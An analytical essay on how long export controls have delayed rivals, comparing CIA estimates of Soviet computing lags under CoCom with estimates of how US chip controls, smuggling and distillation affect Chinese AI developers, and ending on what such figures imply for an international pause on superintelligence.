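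First-delivery dates also understate the lag of a country that can make a few good machines but not many. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. The American firm DEC had almost 100,000 of its PDP-11 minicomputers installed by the end of 1981, while Soviet officials hoped to be making 1,000 copies a year by 1982. The CIA thought that allowing for quantity, quality and value for money would add about four years to the mainframe lag, making it eleven or twelve years. In an earlier assessment, the CIA had concluded that Soviet designs were at least a generation behind but that mass production was the worse problem.

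The right measure of the gap depends on what the computers were for. The 1985 analysts believed the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military and civilian projects, but that other users would have to wait. First delivery is probably the better milestone for a missile program, and volume production is the better one for the economy.

Even a long lag in computing did not necessarily delay weapons. Soviet long-range missiles carried three computers each, in case one failed. Individual computers had failed in flight tests, but no test had failed because of them. The extra computers made up for unreliable parts, perhaps adding weight or expense but not delay. The analysts thought that the lack of fast computers had probably hurt missile defence and large command systems, which could not get around the problem so easily.

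Other official estimates from the 1980s were broadly similar. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* puts the technology available for future Soviet weapons about five years behind the West's, and as much as fifteen years behind in some areas of computing. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of their 1987 review, gives an average gap of roughly five to ten years for technology with both civilian and military uses. The Academies' panel relied partly on American intelligence, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

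### Causes inside the Soviet Union

The CIA's 1985 report lists nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computers, and the embargo is not one of them. Factories met their production quotas at the expense of quality. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what colleagues elsewhere had already done. Design institutes drew up products that factories could not make without a redesign. Some officials also worried that more computers would weaken the state's control of information.

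The Soviet Union's isolation was partly its own choice. Goodman writes in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* that the country long differed from the West in its philosophy of computing, its institutions and how it used computers, and began to reassess the value of computing only in the late 1950s. Other industrial countries mostly came to terms with the dominant American companies and learned from them, while the Soviet Union kept its distance and quickly fell behind.

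Copying then made it hard to catch up. It let Soviet designers avoid the risk of a failed design and use existing software, but they could not finish a copy until the original was on sale. The 1985 analysts estimated that a Soviet team would need one to four years just to work out how an American microprocessor was made. Engineers then had to adapt the design to cruder factories. Once the bloc had committed itself to IBM's design, it had to keep its later machines compatible, which meant waiting for IBM again. According to the CIA, published and proprietary IBM documents helped the Ryad designers more than IBM hardware did. An embargo on machines could do little to stop the bloc from getting the published documents.

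Even when a supplier agreed to sell, the Soviet Union could struggle to use what it bought. In December 1976, a Japanese company delivered a factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which stores data on wires coated with magnetic film and withstands radiation well. The company also supplied documents detailed enough to build another factory, and it stopped making plated-wire memory itself that year. The Yerevan factory could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first eighteen months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of its capacity. The CIA attributed the low output to poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

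Refusing the sale would have harmed the Soviet Union very little in that period, as with Xerox's unused photocopiers. Gustafson's *Selling the Russians the Rope?* treats a buyer's ability to absorb imported technology and build on it as the most important question in the long run.

The embargo did have some effect. The same CIA analysts thought that complete factories or detailed production know-how would let the Soviet Union narrow a particular gap, at least for a while. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* describes Soviet plans to put computers in schools. Officials were inclined to buy a complete Western computer factory for the program, but CoCom's rules were a "major obstacle" because the factory would include equipment for making fast microprocessors. The other option was to import finished personal computers, but a shortage of foreign currency and a fear of stifling domestic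 production limited this.

### Looking for the embargo's share

One way to isolate the embargo's effect would be to compare products that CoCom controlled with similar products that it did not:

embargo's share of the lag = lag in controlled products − lag in similar uncontrolled products

If the Soviet Union trailed by eight years in controlled electronics and by six in comparable uncontrolled electronics, subtraction would attribute about two years of the gap to the embargo. Selection is again a problem, because CoCom chose to control advanced products, which the Soviet Union would have found harder to make anyway. The subtraction would therefore probably overstate the embargo's effect. It could also understate the effect, because a shortage of controlled chips would delay uncontrolled products that used them.

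No study seems to have done this convincingly. The National Academies wrote in 1987 that the question of which controls worked better than others "remains unanswered". A few facts in the CIA's reports allow a rough attempt.

Software came closest to being an uncontrolled product. Export rules covered some of it, but anyone who obtained one copy of a program could immediately make more. The Soviet Union still trailed by five to ten years in large software systems, about as far as in much of its hardware. This is only weak evidence that the embargo was not the main cause of either lag, because programmers could not easily develop software for machines they did not have, and the agency named the hardware lag as one cause of the software lag.

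Disk drives allow a comparison between two countries under the same embargo. The Soviet Union announced a 200-megabyte drive about ten years after IBM's equivalent appeared. Bulgaria had begun making a comparable drive, in small numbers, four years before the Soviet announcement. The embargo alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union took four years longer than a much smaller ally. The bloc was dividing up work on computers, so the Soviet Union may have been content to leave disk drives to Bulgaria. If so, the four-year difference is weak evidence about Soviet ability. Bulgaria's lag of about six years behind IBM could still have any mixture of causes.

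A before-and-after comparison is no easier, because CoCom is nearly as old as the electronic computer and there was no earlier period in which Soviet computing developed without the embargo. Soviet scientists built electronic computers almost as early as Western ones, according to the earlier CIA assessment, and their industry then fell behind while the embargo was in force. Serious harm from the embargo could explain this, but so could Soviet industry being bad at mass production, which mattered more as computers became common. *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, a chapter in the Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 study, traces the country's reliance on foreign technology back about 300 years.

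The embargo became stricter in the early 1980s, and Soviet documents provide limited evidence of the result. A KGB officer code-named Farewell gave the West papers on the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. The Soviets estimated that about 70 per cent of the items they obtained were subject to export controls, and the share was apparently the same in 1981–85 as in the previous five years, when controls were looser. One might expect stricter controls to reduce that share, although a longer list of controlled goods would have pushed it back up. Soviet agencies met only about a third of their requirements each year, so the controls probably slowed the buying. The Academies' panel wrote that how far this slowed the deployment of advanced weapons "is not known".

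### Putting a price on the controls

In 1985 the US Defense Department sponsored a study that tried to value export controls in dollars. Military and technical experts started with about 2,000 export applications and picked out 79 that involved militarily important technology the Soviet Union could probably copy. The government had rejected most of these applications in 1983 and 1984. The experts estimated that if it had approved all of them, the Soviet Union would have saved $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over thirteen years, and the United States and its allies would have had to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up.

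The National Academies objected that the study counted rejected applications as successful denials, although nobody had checked whether the Soviet Union obtained the goods elsewhere or could have used them. Both omissions make the benefit of denial look larger, and the first matters more over time as other sellers appear. The study only partly explained the experts' criteria, and the panel asked the Defense Department for the supporting data but received none.

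The study also claimed that the Soviet acquisition program as a whole cost the West perhaps $20 billion to $50 billion a year. That is around forty times the yearly cost the experts had calculated for the 79 cases, and the panel found no support for it in the text. It was still the figure people quoted. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* repeated it as the Pentagon's estimate of the cost to Western defence budgets.

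Even an accurate dollar estimate of the savings would not show the delay in years. According to the Farewell papers, two Soviet ministries saved $800 million worth of research between 1976 and 1980, which the National Academies put at over 100,000 man-years of work. If those ministries had 50,000 suitable researchers and could not hire more, doing the work themselves would have taken two years. With more researchers to spare, they might have done it without any delay. The officials who reported the savings also had a reason to exaggerate them.

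The Academies' review, *Balancing the National Interest*, estimated that export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985. The consultant William Finan led the work. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion of the total, and lost sales to the Soviet bloc only $1.4 billion. The rest came from paperwork, denied licences, lower research spending and lost profits abroad. For most of these items, Finan compared the existing rules with a world in which every CoCom member ran the same system. The figure is therefore mainly the cost of American controls being stricter than those of its allies. It does not measure what the United States would have gained by abolishing controls, and it includes no estimate of their benefits.

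The panel also had doubts about such sums. It called reducing all the effects on business to a single number "a practical impossibility", then soon presented its approximation. The panel concluded that controls raised Soviet costs and hindered acquisition but seldom stopped it completely, and that there was still a compelling case for having them. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* gave a simpler account, reporting that the controls had not significantly improved national security.

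### The machines behind the quiet submarines

The Western machines that supposedly made Soviet submarines quieter were propeller cutters from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives the price as $17.4 million for four machines in 1981 and $10.7 million for four smaller ones in 1983. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers and software that controlled the first four. Those machines could move in nine independent directions, or axes, at once, and the smaller ones in five. CoCom banned the sale of machines with more than two axes, so the companies told their governments that they were exporting something simpler.

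Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, cites a Pentagon official's estimate that the sale advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years. The United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over the next fifteen to twenty years to make up for it. That is about a thousand times what the Soviet Union paid. Other estimates of the damage run from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range so wide that probably no one had measured it.

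The machines could well have helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) explains that a propeller makes noise when its blades pass through the uneven water behind the hull. The right shape reduces this noise, but the factory has to cut it very accurately. One or two machines could supply enough propellers for a large part of the fleet, without the Soviet Union having to copy the machines first. A navy can also put a new propeller on an old submarine, whereas most other ways of making a submarine quieter have to be built in from the start. The sale differed from the Yerevan factory in all these respects.

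But Soviet submarines were already getting quieter. According to *Victor III-class*, that class entered service in 1979 with its machinery mounted on rafts to reduce noise. Cote's *The Third Battle*, a history of submarine warfare, dates the period of "acoustic parity" from 1980. The first two Toshiba machines were not in place until the end of 1983, so none could have cut a propeller before then.

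American officials also changed their minds about which machines made the submarine propellers. They first thought it was the nine-axis machines. Later they believed that those were for aircraft carriers and that the submarine propellers came from the five-axis machines, which began work only in late 1984. If so, the damage began later than assumed and came from the cheaper sale.

Espionage may also explain the quieter Soviet submarines. John Walker, an American sailor who spied for the Soviet Union, helped reveal how easily the US Navy could hear Soviet submarines. The Naval Institute's account suggests that this is why the Soviet Navy took silencing seriously, and the National Interest's *Russia's Victor III* reports that some naval circles called the Victor IIIs "Walker submarines". Walker and Toshiba may both have been necessary for the new propellers, since the Soviet Navy might not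 have ordered the machines without his information. If so, attributing the full gain to each would count it twice.

The official estimate of seven to ten years implies that without the machines, the Soviet Union would not have had equally good propellers until between 1991 and 1994. Testing that estimate would require knowing what Soviet factories could already cut in 1984 and whether another company would have sold them something similar. Japan disputed the American account of the damage. The United States was seeking compensation from Japan and Norway, which gave it a reason to prefer a high figure. Sound recordings of the same submarine before and after it received a new propeller might be better evidence, because little else about it would have changed. If the US Navy made such recordings, they are probably still secret.

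## Estimates of what chip controls have cost China's AI developers

Analysts usually measure China's position in AI much as the CIA measured Soviet computers, by matching a Chinese model with an earlier American one and counting the months between them. This lag does not show when Chinese developers would have built the same model if they had had the chips they were denied.

The United States first restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and it tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump loosened them when he agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell China the H200, a chip from 2024. The terms in the Federal Register cap shipments of such a chip to China at half of what American customers buy. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent better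 chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for large rentals. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Anyone estimating the delay therefore has to specify which of these rules to suppose were never imposed, and which outcome to measure, such as the date a Chinese company releases a model of a given ability, the date a Chinese factory makes a given chip, or the number of chips the country obtains in a year. Published figures imply that China trails by between three months and more than twenty years, depending on the outcome.

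### How far Chinese models trail

Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this is often used to compare the two countries. Dborin explains in *Prediction* that the analyst takes the best open model's score on a test and finds when a closed model first scored as well.

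The research group Epoch AI does this with its own index of general ability. The British government's AI Security Institute did it with cybersecurity tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used seventeen tests, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| Source | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
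|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, earlier average | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 |

The gap between the last two rows is a reason to distrust the shortest lags. Developers can train a model on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, which inflates its score.

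The lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. The four-month lag on Epoch AI's index corresponds to 8 points, so the best closed models were gaining about two points a month. If they gained four points a month and Chinese models stayed 8 points behind, the lag would fall to two months, even though the gap in ability would be the same.

Comparing release dates can also understate the gap. If an American company finishes a model in January and uses it internally until releasing it in April, a Chinese model finished and released in July that matches it is three months behind by release date but six months behind by completion date. Chinese companies may also hold models back, so the correction depends on the difference between the two sides' delays.

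None of these estimates shows how far behind Chinese developers would have been without the controls. If they could at best have drawn level with the Americans, the controls have delayed them by at most the whole lag, which is about four months on Epoch AI's figures for 2026. But open models can trail closed ones even when their developers are free to buy chips. Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta, scored 40 on a combined measure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, while OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. Open models did not close that gap until Meta released a larger Llama in July 2024, although no export control kept Meta from buying chips. The comparison with Chinese developers is imperfect because American companies mostly keep their best models closed.

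### Learning from American models

Chinese models get some of their abilities from American ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. This takes less computing than developing the same abilities independently. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents showed increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip*, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI.

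China's commerce ministry rejects the accusation. In a statement translated by CSET, it said Washington ignores facts that include the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance only by distillation.

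According to The News International, researchers at DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, estimated in October 2026 that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine months if they completely lost access to distillation. This counterfactual implies that distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months. However, it concerns losing access to answers from American models rather than to American chips.

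The two kinds of denial probably interact. A developer with too few chips can rely on distillation, and one that can't distil can use more computing power for its own experiments. Blocking only chips or only distillation may therefore cause little delay, while blocking both could cause a longer delay than the sum of the separate ones.

In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate homegrown Chinese capabilities from those that depend on the United States, such as capabilities gained through distillation or smuggled chips. They are right that a single estimate of the lag mixes the two. Chinese developers can't distil a model before they have access to it, much as Soviet engineers could not finish copying an IBM computer before it went on sale.

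### How far Chinese chipmaking trails

The lags for chips are measured in years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that opposed selling advanced Nvidia chips to China, collected many of the relevant dates in two 2025 papers, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* and *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* The lags below follow from those dates.

| Chinese milestone | Earlier equivalent | Lag |
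|---|---|---|
| Huawei chip matching the H200, planned for late 2027 at the earliest | Nvidia, March 2024 | At least 3.5 years |
| Most advanced process in Chinese factories, 2025: 7 nanometres | TSMC of Taiwan, 2018 | 7 years |
| Prototype immersion lithography machine, 2025 | First commercial sale by ASML of the Netherlands, 2003 | 22 years |

The middle row measures the age of the technology in use, as the CIA did with Soviet tape drives. Chinese factories may have first reached 7 nanometres well before 2025, which would shorten the lag to first production. The last row compares a prototype with a product, so it understates the gap.

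Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto silicon. China's 22-year lag in making them has not caused an equal lag in its chips, because China could still buy some of ASML's older immersion machines when IFP wrote in October 2025, and those can make 7-nanometre chips. Refusing to sell those older machines would presumably delay China far more than the existing controls on newer ones. One analyst whom IFP cites thought China was unlikely to gain much capability in immersion machines within ten years.

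Nvidia's H200 has only about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read its memory) than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025. The 910C is better evidence of Huawei's design skill than of Chinese manufacturing, because every Huawei AI chip that investigators are known to have taken apart contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

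Volume is the more serious weakness. Estimates of the share of Huawei's chips that are usable range from 5 to 20 per cent, compared with a likely 60 to 80 per cent for Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell. After adjusting for quality, IFP put Huawei's output at 1 to 4 per cent of American companies' in 2025 and expected 1 to 2 per cent in 2026.

These figures do not show how far Chinese chipmaking would have come without controls. Nvidia already had 90 per cent of China's AI computing market before the controls, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese chips trailed in 2022 as well. The restrictions on equipment have very likely widened the manufacturing gap, but those on Nvidia may narrow it by leaving more customers to Huawei. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) thought tighter curbs added to Beijing's incentive to develop its own chips. IFP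 replies that Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers, so extra demand would not help it much.

### Counting chips with and without exports

IFP's October 2025 report does state a counterfactual. It calculates how much AI computing power American and Chinese companies would obtain from chips made in 2026 under nine scenarios, from a perfectly enforced ban to unlimited sales. The unit is one B300, Nvidia's flagship chip at the time:

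US advantage = chips American companies obtain ÷ (chips China makes + chips China buys or smuggles)

American designers would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, and Chinese designers would produce the equivalent of 167,000. If China got none of the American chips, American companies would keep three-quarters of them, or 5.17 million, and other countries would take the rest. American companies would then have about 31 times as much as Chinese designers produced.

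| Scenario for 2026 | Chips China obtains, in B300 equivalents | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sales banned, no smuggling | 167,000 | 31 |
| Sales banned, China smuggles 4% of US output | 443,000 | 11.7 |
| China buys the share of Nvidia's output that it bought before the controls | 1.3 million | 4.0 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.1 million | 2.4 |

The chip totals follow from IFP's assumptions, and all four rows assume Nvidia could make extra chips for China without taking them from other customers. In the most extreme of the nine scenarios, China leads by a factor of 1.1. The third row is the most useful for estimating delay because its counterfactual is the situation before the controls.

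When IFP repeated the exercise for the H200 in December 2025, it found an advantage of 21 to 49 times with no sales or smuggling. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce it to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, though the body of the report gives the lower figure as 1.3. Much of the spread depends on whether American companies learn to use a form of low-precision arithmetic that Blackwell chips support and the H200 does not.

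IFP did not convert its ratio into years, but its production figures allow a rough estimate. If American companies also kept three-quarters of output in earlier years, they obtained about 690,000 B300 equivalents in 2024 and 2.75 million in 2025. With normal Nvidia sales, China would get 1.3 million in 2026, which would put its supply about a year and a half behind theirs. Under a ban with smuggling, it would get 443,000, which would put it about two years and four months behind, assuming American supply also quadrupled each year before 2024. The ban would therefore set back China's chip supply by about nine months, or about eighteen months without smuggling.

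This is a delay in obtaining chips in a single year, and AI models may be delayed by less. It also covers only the refusal to sell chips, because IFP keeps the controls on chipmaking equipment in every scenario. Removing those controls too would require estimating what Chinese factories would have built with several more years of foreign machines.

Some of IFP's other assumptions are debatable. Its figure of 167,000 Chinese chips starts from the average of two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000, and adds 50% for other companies. But IFP also says that the high-bandwidth memory China can make in 2026 would support only about 55,000 B300 equivalents of Huawei chips. The rest would need memory from stockpiles or smugglers. If China had only those 55,000, the American advantage would exceed 90 to 1.

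The ratio is also much smaller if it covers all the chips each country owns instead of one year's output. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a threefold advantage before accounting for the better quality of American chips. IFP itself cites a fivefold advantage in AI supercomputers. These counts are uncertain because Chinese owners disclose little. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered only 10 to 20 per cent of Chinese capacity.

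Events in 2026 did not follow any of the nine scenarios. The United States allowed capped H200 sales, and Brookings reports that China approved only some of the imports because it wanted to become self-reliant. Chinese officials had already pressed DeepSeek, which owned Nvidia chips, to work with Huawei's chips. IFP blames that pressure for a training run that DeepSeek failed to complete. China's own policy caused that delay, even if American controls were part of the reason for the policy.

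### Smuggled, stockpiled and rented chips

Smuggling 4 per cent of American output is enough to cut the advantage from 31 to under 12. To estimate smuggling, IFP started from an estimate that China smuggled 140,000 chips in 2024 and assumed that smugglers would take the same share when output was more than seven times larger.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares Taiwan's records of server exports, which list the destination country, with China's import records, which list the country of manufacture. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Servers shipped through Malaysia would produce this mismatch, because Taiwan would record them as exports to Malaysia and China would record them as imports from Taiwan. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but the average price of the servers that arrived through Malaysia and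 Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they contained AI chips.

Nanos and colleagues value this trade at at least about $11 billion in 2026. They also say, based partly on private sources, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Both numbers can be roughly converted into chip counts using IFP's figures for the price and power use of an eight-chip B300 server.

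| Basis for the smuggling estimate | Smuggled chips, in B300 equivalents | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| $11 billion of servers at about $530,000 each | 166,000 | 15.5 |
| IFP's 4% | 276,000 | 11.7 |
| 1.5 gigawatts, if all the chips are H200s | 310,000 | 10.8 |
| 1.5 gigawatts, if all the chips are B300s | 795,000 | 5.4 |

The last two rows probably exaggerate smuggling in 2026, because China may have accumulated those chips over several years. The first row leaves out chips that reached China from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source. IFP's 4 per cent looks reasonable against these figures, though the true advantage could plausibly be half or one and a half times its estimate.

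Stockpiles delay the effect of a supplier's refusal to sell. Through 2024, Huawei reportedly obtained 2.9 million processors from TSMC illicitly, enough for the equivalent of 290,000 B300s, which is more than IFP expected China to make in all of 2026. Huawei also bought Korean memory before the December 2024 ban. That ban would have had little visible effect in 2025 because the stock had not run out.

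IFP's count omits rented chips, which complicate the most popular argument against the controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Kimi K3 arrived about six months before many observers expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones. Analysts in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) thought it showed the limits of chip controls. But according to OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*, Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. K3 is therefore good evidence that the controls leaked, but not that a developer can manage without the chips.

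Chinese developers may be finding it harder to get around the controls. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported new limits on rentals and a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. A company that pays such a price and gets its chips on time has higher costs but isn't delayed. The delay begins when it can't find a seller or runs out of money.

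### What Chinese developers expect to lose

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take twelve months or more per model if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This estimate is a proper counterfactual because it compares the same company with and without the chips.

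But an interval between releases is an awkward measure of delay. If Moonshot released the same models it would have otherwise, the first would be six months late, the second twelve and the third eighteen. If it instead released half as many models, each with twice the improvement, its average rate of progress would not change. The estimate also assumes a complete loss of access, while the November rule requires licences only for large amounts of computing. Moonshot has reportedly already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

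Z.AI planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one of the sources said that the new computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. By that account, the rule might delay the release by up to three months, or more if it slips past March, in addition to the delay caused by the distillation blocks.

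Despite the delay to GLM-5.5, Z.AI may have reached much of the ability it planned for that model on time, if its claims about GLM-5.4 are true. It released GLM-5.4 in late November with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, about the size it planned for GLM-5.5.

Developers know their own schedules better than outsiders do, but these figures are forecasts and reach the public through anonymous sources. A company might exaggerate the damage to win government help, or understate it to reassure investors. By mid-2027, researchers should be able to compare the forecasts with actual releases.

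### Studies with a comparison group

A better design would compare developers affected by the controls with similar developers who were not. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They examined how often developers copied open-source projects related to language models to modify them, before and after major American policy announcements, and used American developers as the comparison group.

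Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra copy of each project every eight weeks. The policies caused this increase if Chinese activity would otherwise have changed by the same amount as American activity. That is a strong assumption, because Chinese companies were releasing popular open models in the same years and Beijing was promoting open-source software. Jin and colleagues claim only that the pattern is consistent with a response to the controls.

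The study measures developer activity, so it cannot show whether any model arrived earlier or later. A study of thirty firms, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no negative effect of semiconductor controls on innovation, but it cannot show this either. No published study seems to have estimated the delay to Chinese models by comparing affected and unaffected companies.

The November 2026 rule might make an estimate possible. It should hurt companies that rent chips abroad more than those that own enough chips in China, so researchers could compare how the two groups' scores on private tests change over the following year. They would have to separate the rule's effect from that of the distillation blocks, which tightened at about the same time and hit some of the same companies.

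### How a short model lag and a long chip lag fit together

A country can be years behind in making chips but only months behind in models because training one model takes a small part of a large country's computing. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing a year and Chinese companies have 10. If the largest American training run uses 5 units, a Chinese company with half of China's computing can match it. The two models might appear a few months apart. But China would have 5 units left for all other companies, experiments and customers, while the United States would have 95.

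RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares China's AI developers to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make a flagship product but not many. The chip shortage should slow later models by limiting experiments, since IFP thinks leading companies use most of their development computing on research rather than on the models they release. A follower can skip some of those experiments by distilling existing models or reading published research. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability.

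Developers can often use older chips in place of newer ones by spending more. IFP estimates that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50 per cent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. A lag of several years in chip design can therefore raise a developer's costs without delaying its models, provided it can get enough chips. China's difficulty in making large numbers of chips is harder to overcome with money.

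Defenders and critics of the controls tend to focus on different parts of this evidence. RAND concludes that the controls have substantially slowed China's progress, and CFR, another American think tank, argues for keeping them because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. Both have strong evidence about chips, but neither uses it to estimate how long the controls have delayed China's models. They also have to explain why AISI's measure of the model lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months, even though chip controls had been in place for years. Smuggling, rentals and distillation are a plausible explanation. If that is correct, the lag should widen as those routes close.

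Critics reply that scarcity has made Chinese developers better. One commentator told DW that the curbs forced them to be "more creative and efficient", and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls may even be speeding China up. As with India's rocket engine, critics would have to show that the extra effort would not have happened anyway. In IFP's scenarios, a ban with smuggling leaves China with about a third of the chips it would get through normal sales. To come out ahead, its developers would need to get about three times as much out of each chip as they would have learned to get with a full supply. DeepSeek's efficient models don't show whether scarcity helped, because nobody knows how efficient they would have been if the company had owned more chips.

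## Whether past delay figures carry over to a chip-based pause

Western governments used export controls to stay ahead of rivals while their own technology went on improving. When nuclear controls failed, the suppliers still had more bombs than the newcomer. In a chip-based pause, the suppliers would hold back their own AI too, so an outsider whose progress was only slowed would eventually pass them. The delay would have to last until the suppliers were ready to resume or the outsider joined the pause.

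### How a pause would work against an outsider

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft pause agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This American organisation expects that AI far more capable than people would probably cause a catastrophe if developers build it with present methods. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitors those above 10²². Nobody in the coalition could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside an inspected site. The coalition would also outlaw research into better training methods.

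Sixteen H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, would need about twenty years to repeat the final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts that run at 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s.

Coalition members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any outside state. In a later post about such states, MIRI adds that inspections would stop them from secretly using the coalition's chips remotely, and that members would forbid their citizens to fund or assist banned research anywhere. If an outside state still seemed to be heading for superintelligence, the coalition could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling that state's hardware. An estimate of the delay from supplier denial should exclude any time gained by force, like the delay from Israel's strike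 on Syria's reactor.

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in "a couple of years". These estimates are based on how far countries trailed each other in 2025, and they apply to outsiders that can still buy chips. They are therefore rough estimates of T(supplied). The delay is the extra time that denial would add, which Scher and colleagues do not estimate.

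The paper also mentions that a country might need a decade or more to build AI infrastructure if the world had scrapped its existing chips and chip factories, but the draft agreement keeps both.

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction, so the ten years are an assumption and not evidence that an agreement would last that long. The two countries move their chips to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. They also make all AI research public, which would give outsiders every improvement in methods. According to a reply under the follow-up post *Additional research for Plan A*, the plan therefore raises capabilities mainly by adding chips, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects.

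### A fixed target that gets cheaper to reach

A delay figure carries over more easily between programs with similar milestones. A first nuclear test is a fixed target, whereas estimates of the Soviet lag in computers, or of China's current lag in AI models, measure the distance to a leader that keeps advancing. A pause would make AI more like the nuclear case, because the members' best models would stay roughly where they were when the pause began, and an outsider could catch up just by continuing to develop its own.

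It is harder to estimate when an outsider would reach the milestone that most worries the members, a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce one. If it takes ten times as much computing as the best models at the start of a pause, an outsider that has matched those models is still some way from a dangerous system. If it takes only slightly more, the outsider could build one soon after matching them.

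The computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while the enrichment work needed for a bomb hardly changes. This difference matters more than whether the refused goods wear out or get used up. Pakistan needed centrifuge rotors and bellows by the thousand, so each seized shipment left it with fewer machines, but centrifuges, like chips, keep working once a country has them. Refusing to sell chips doesn't affect those a country already owns, although a developer that rents them can lose access overnight.

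Kemp's hypothetical plant needs 5,000 simple centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. A country with 50 of them would need a century. An AI developer with one hundredth of the computing it needs has a much shorter wait, as long as methods keep improving:

years = log(computing needed ÷ computing available) ÷ log(yearly improvement in methods)

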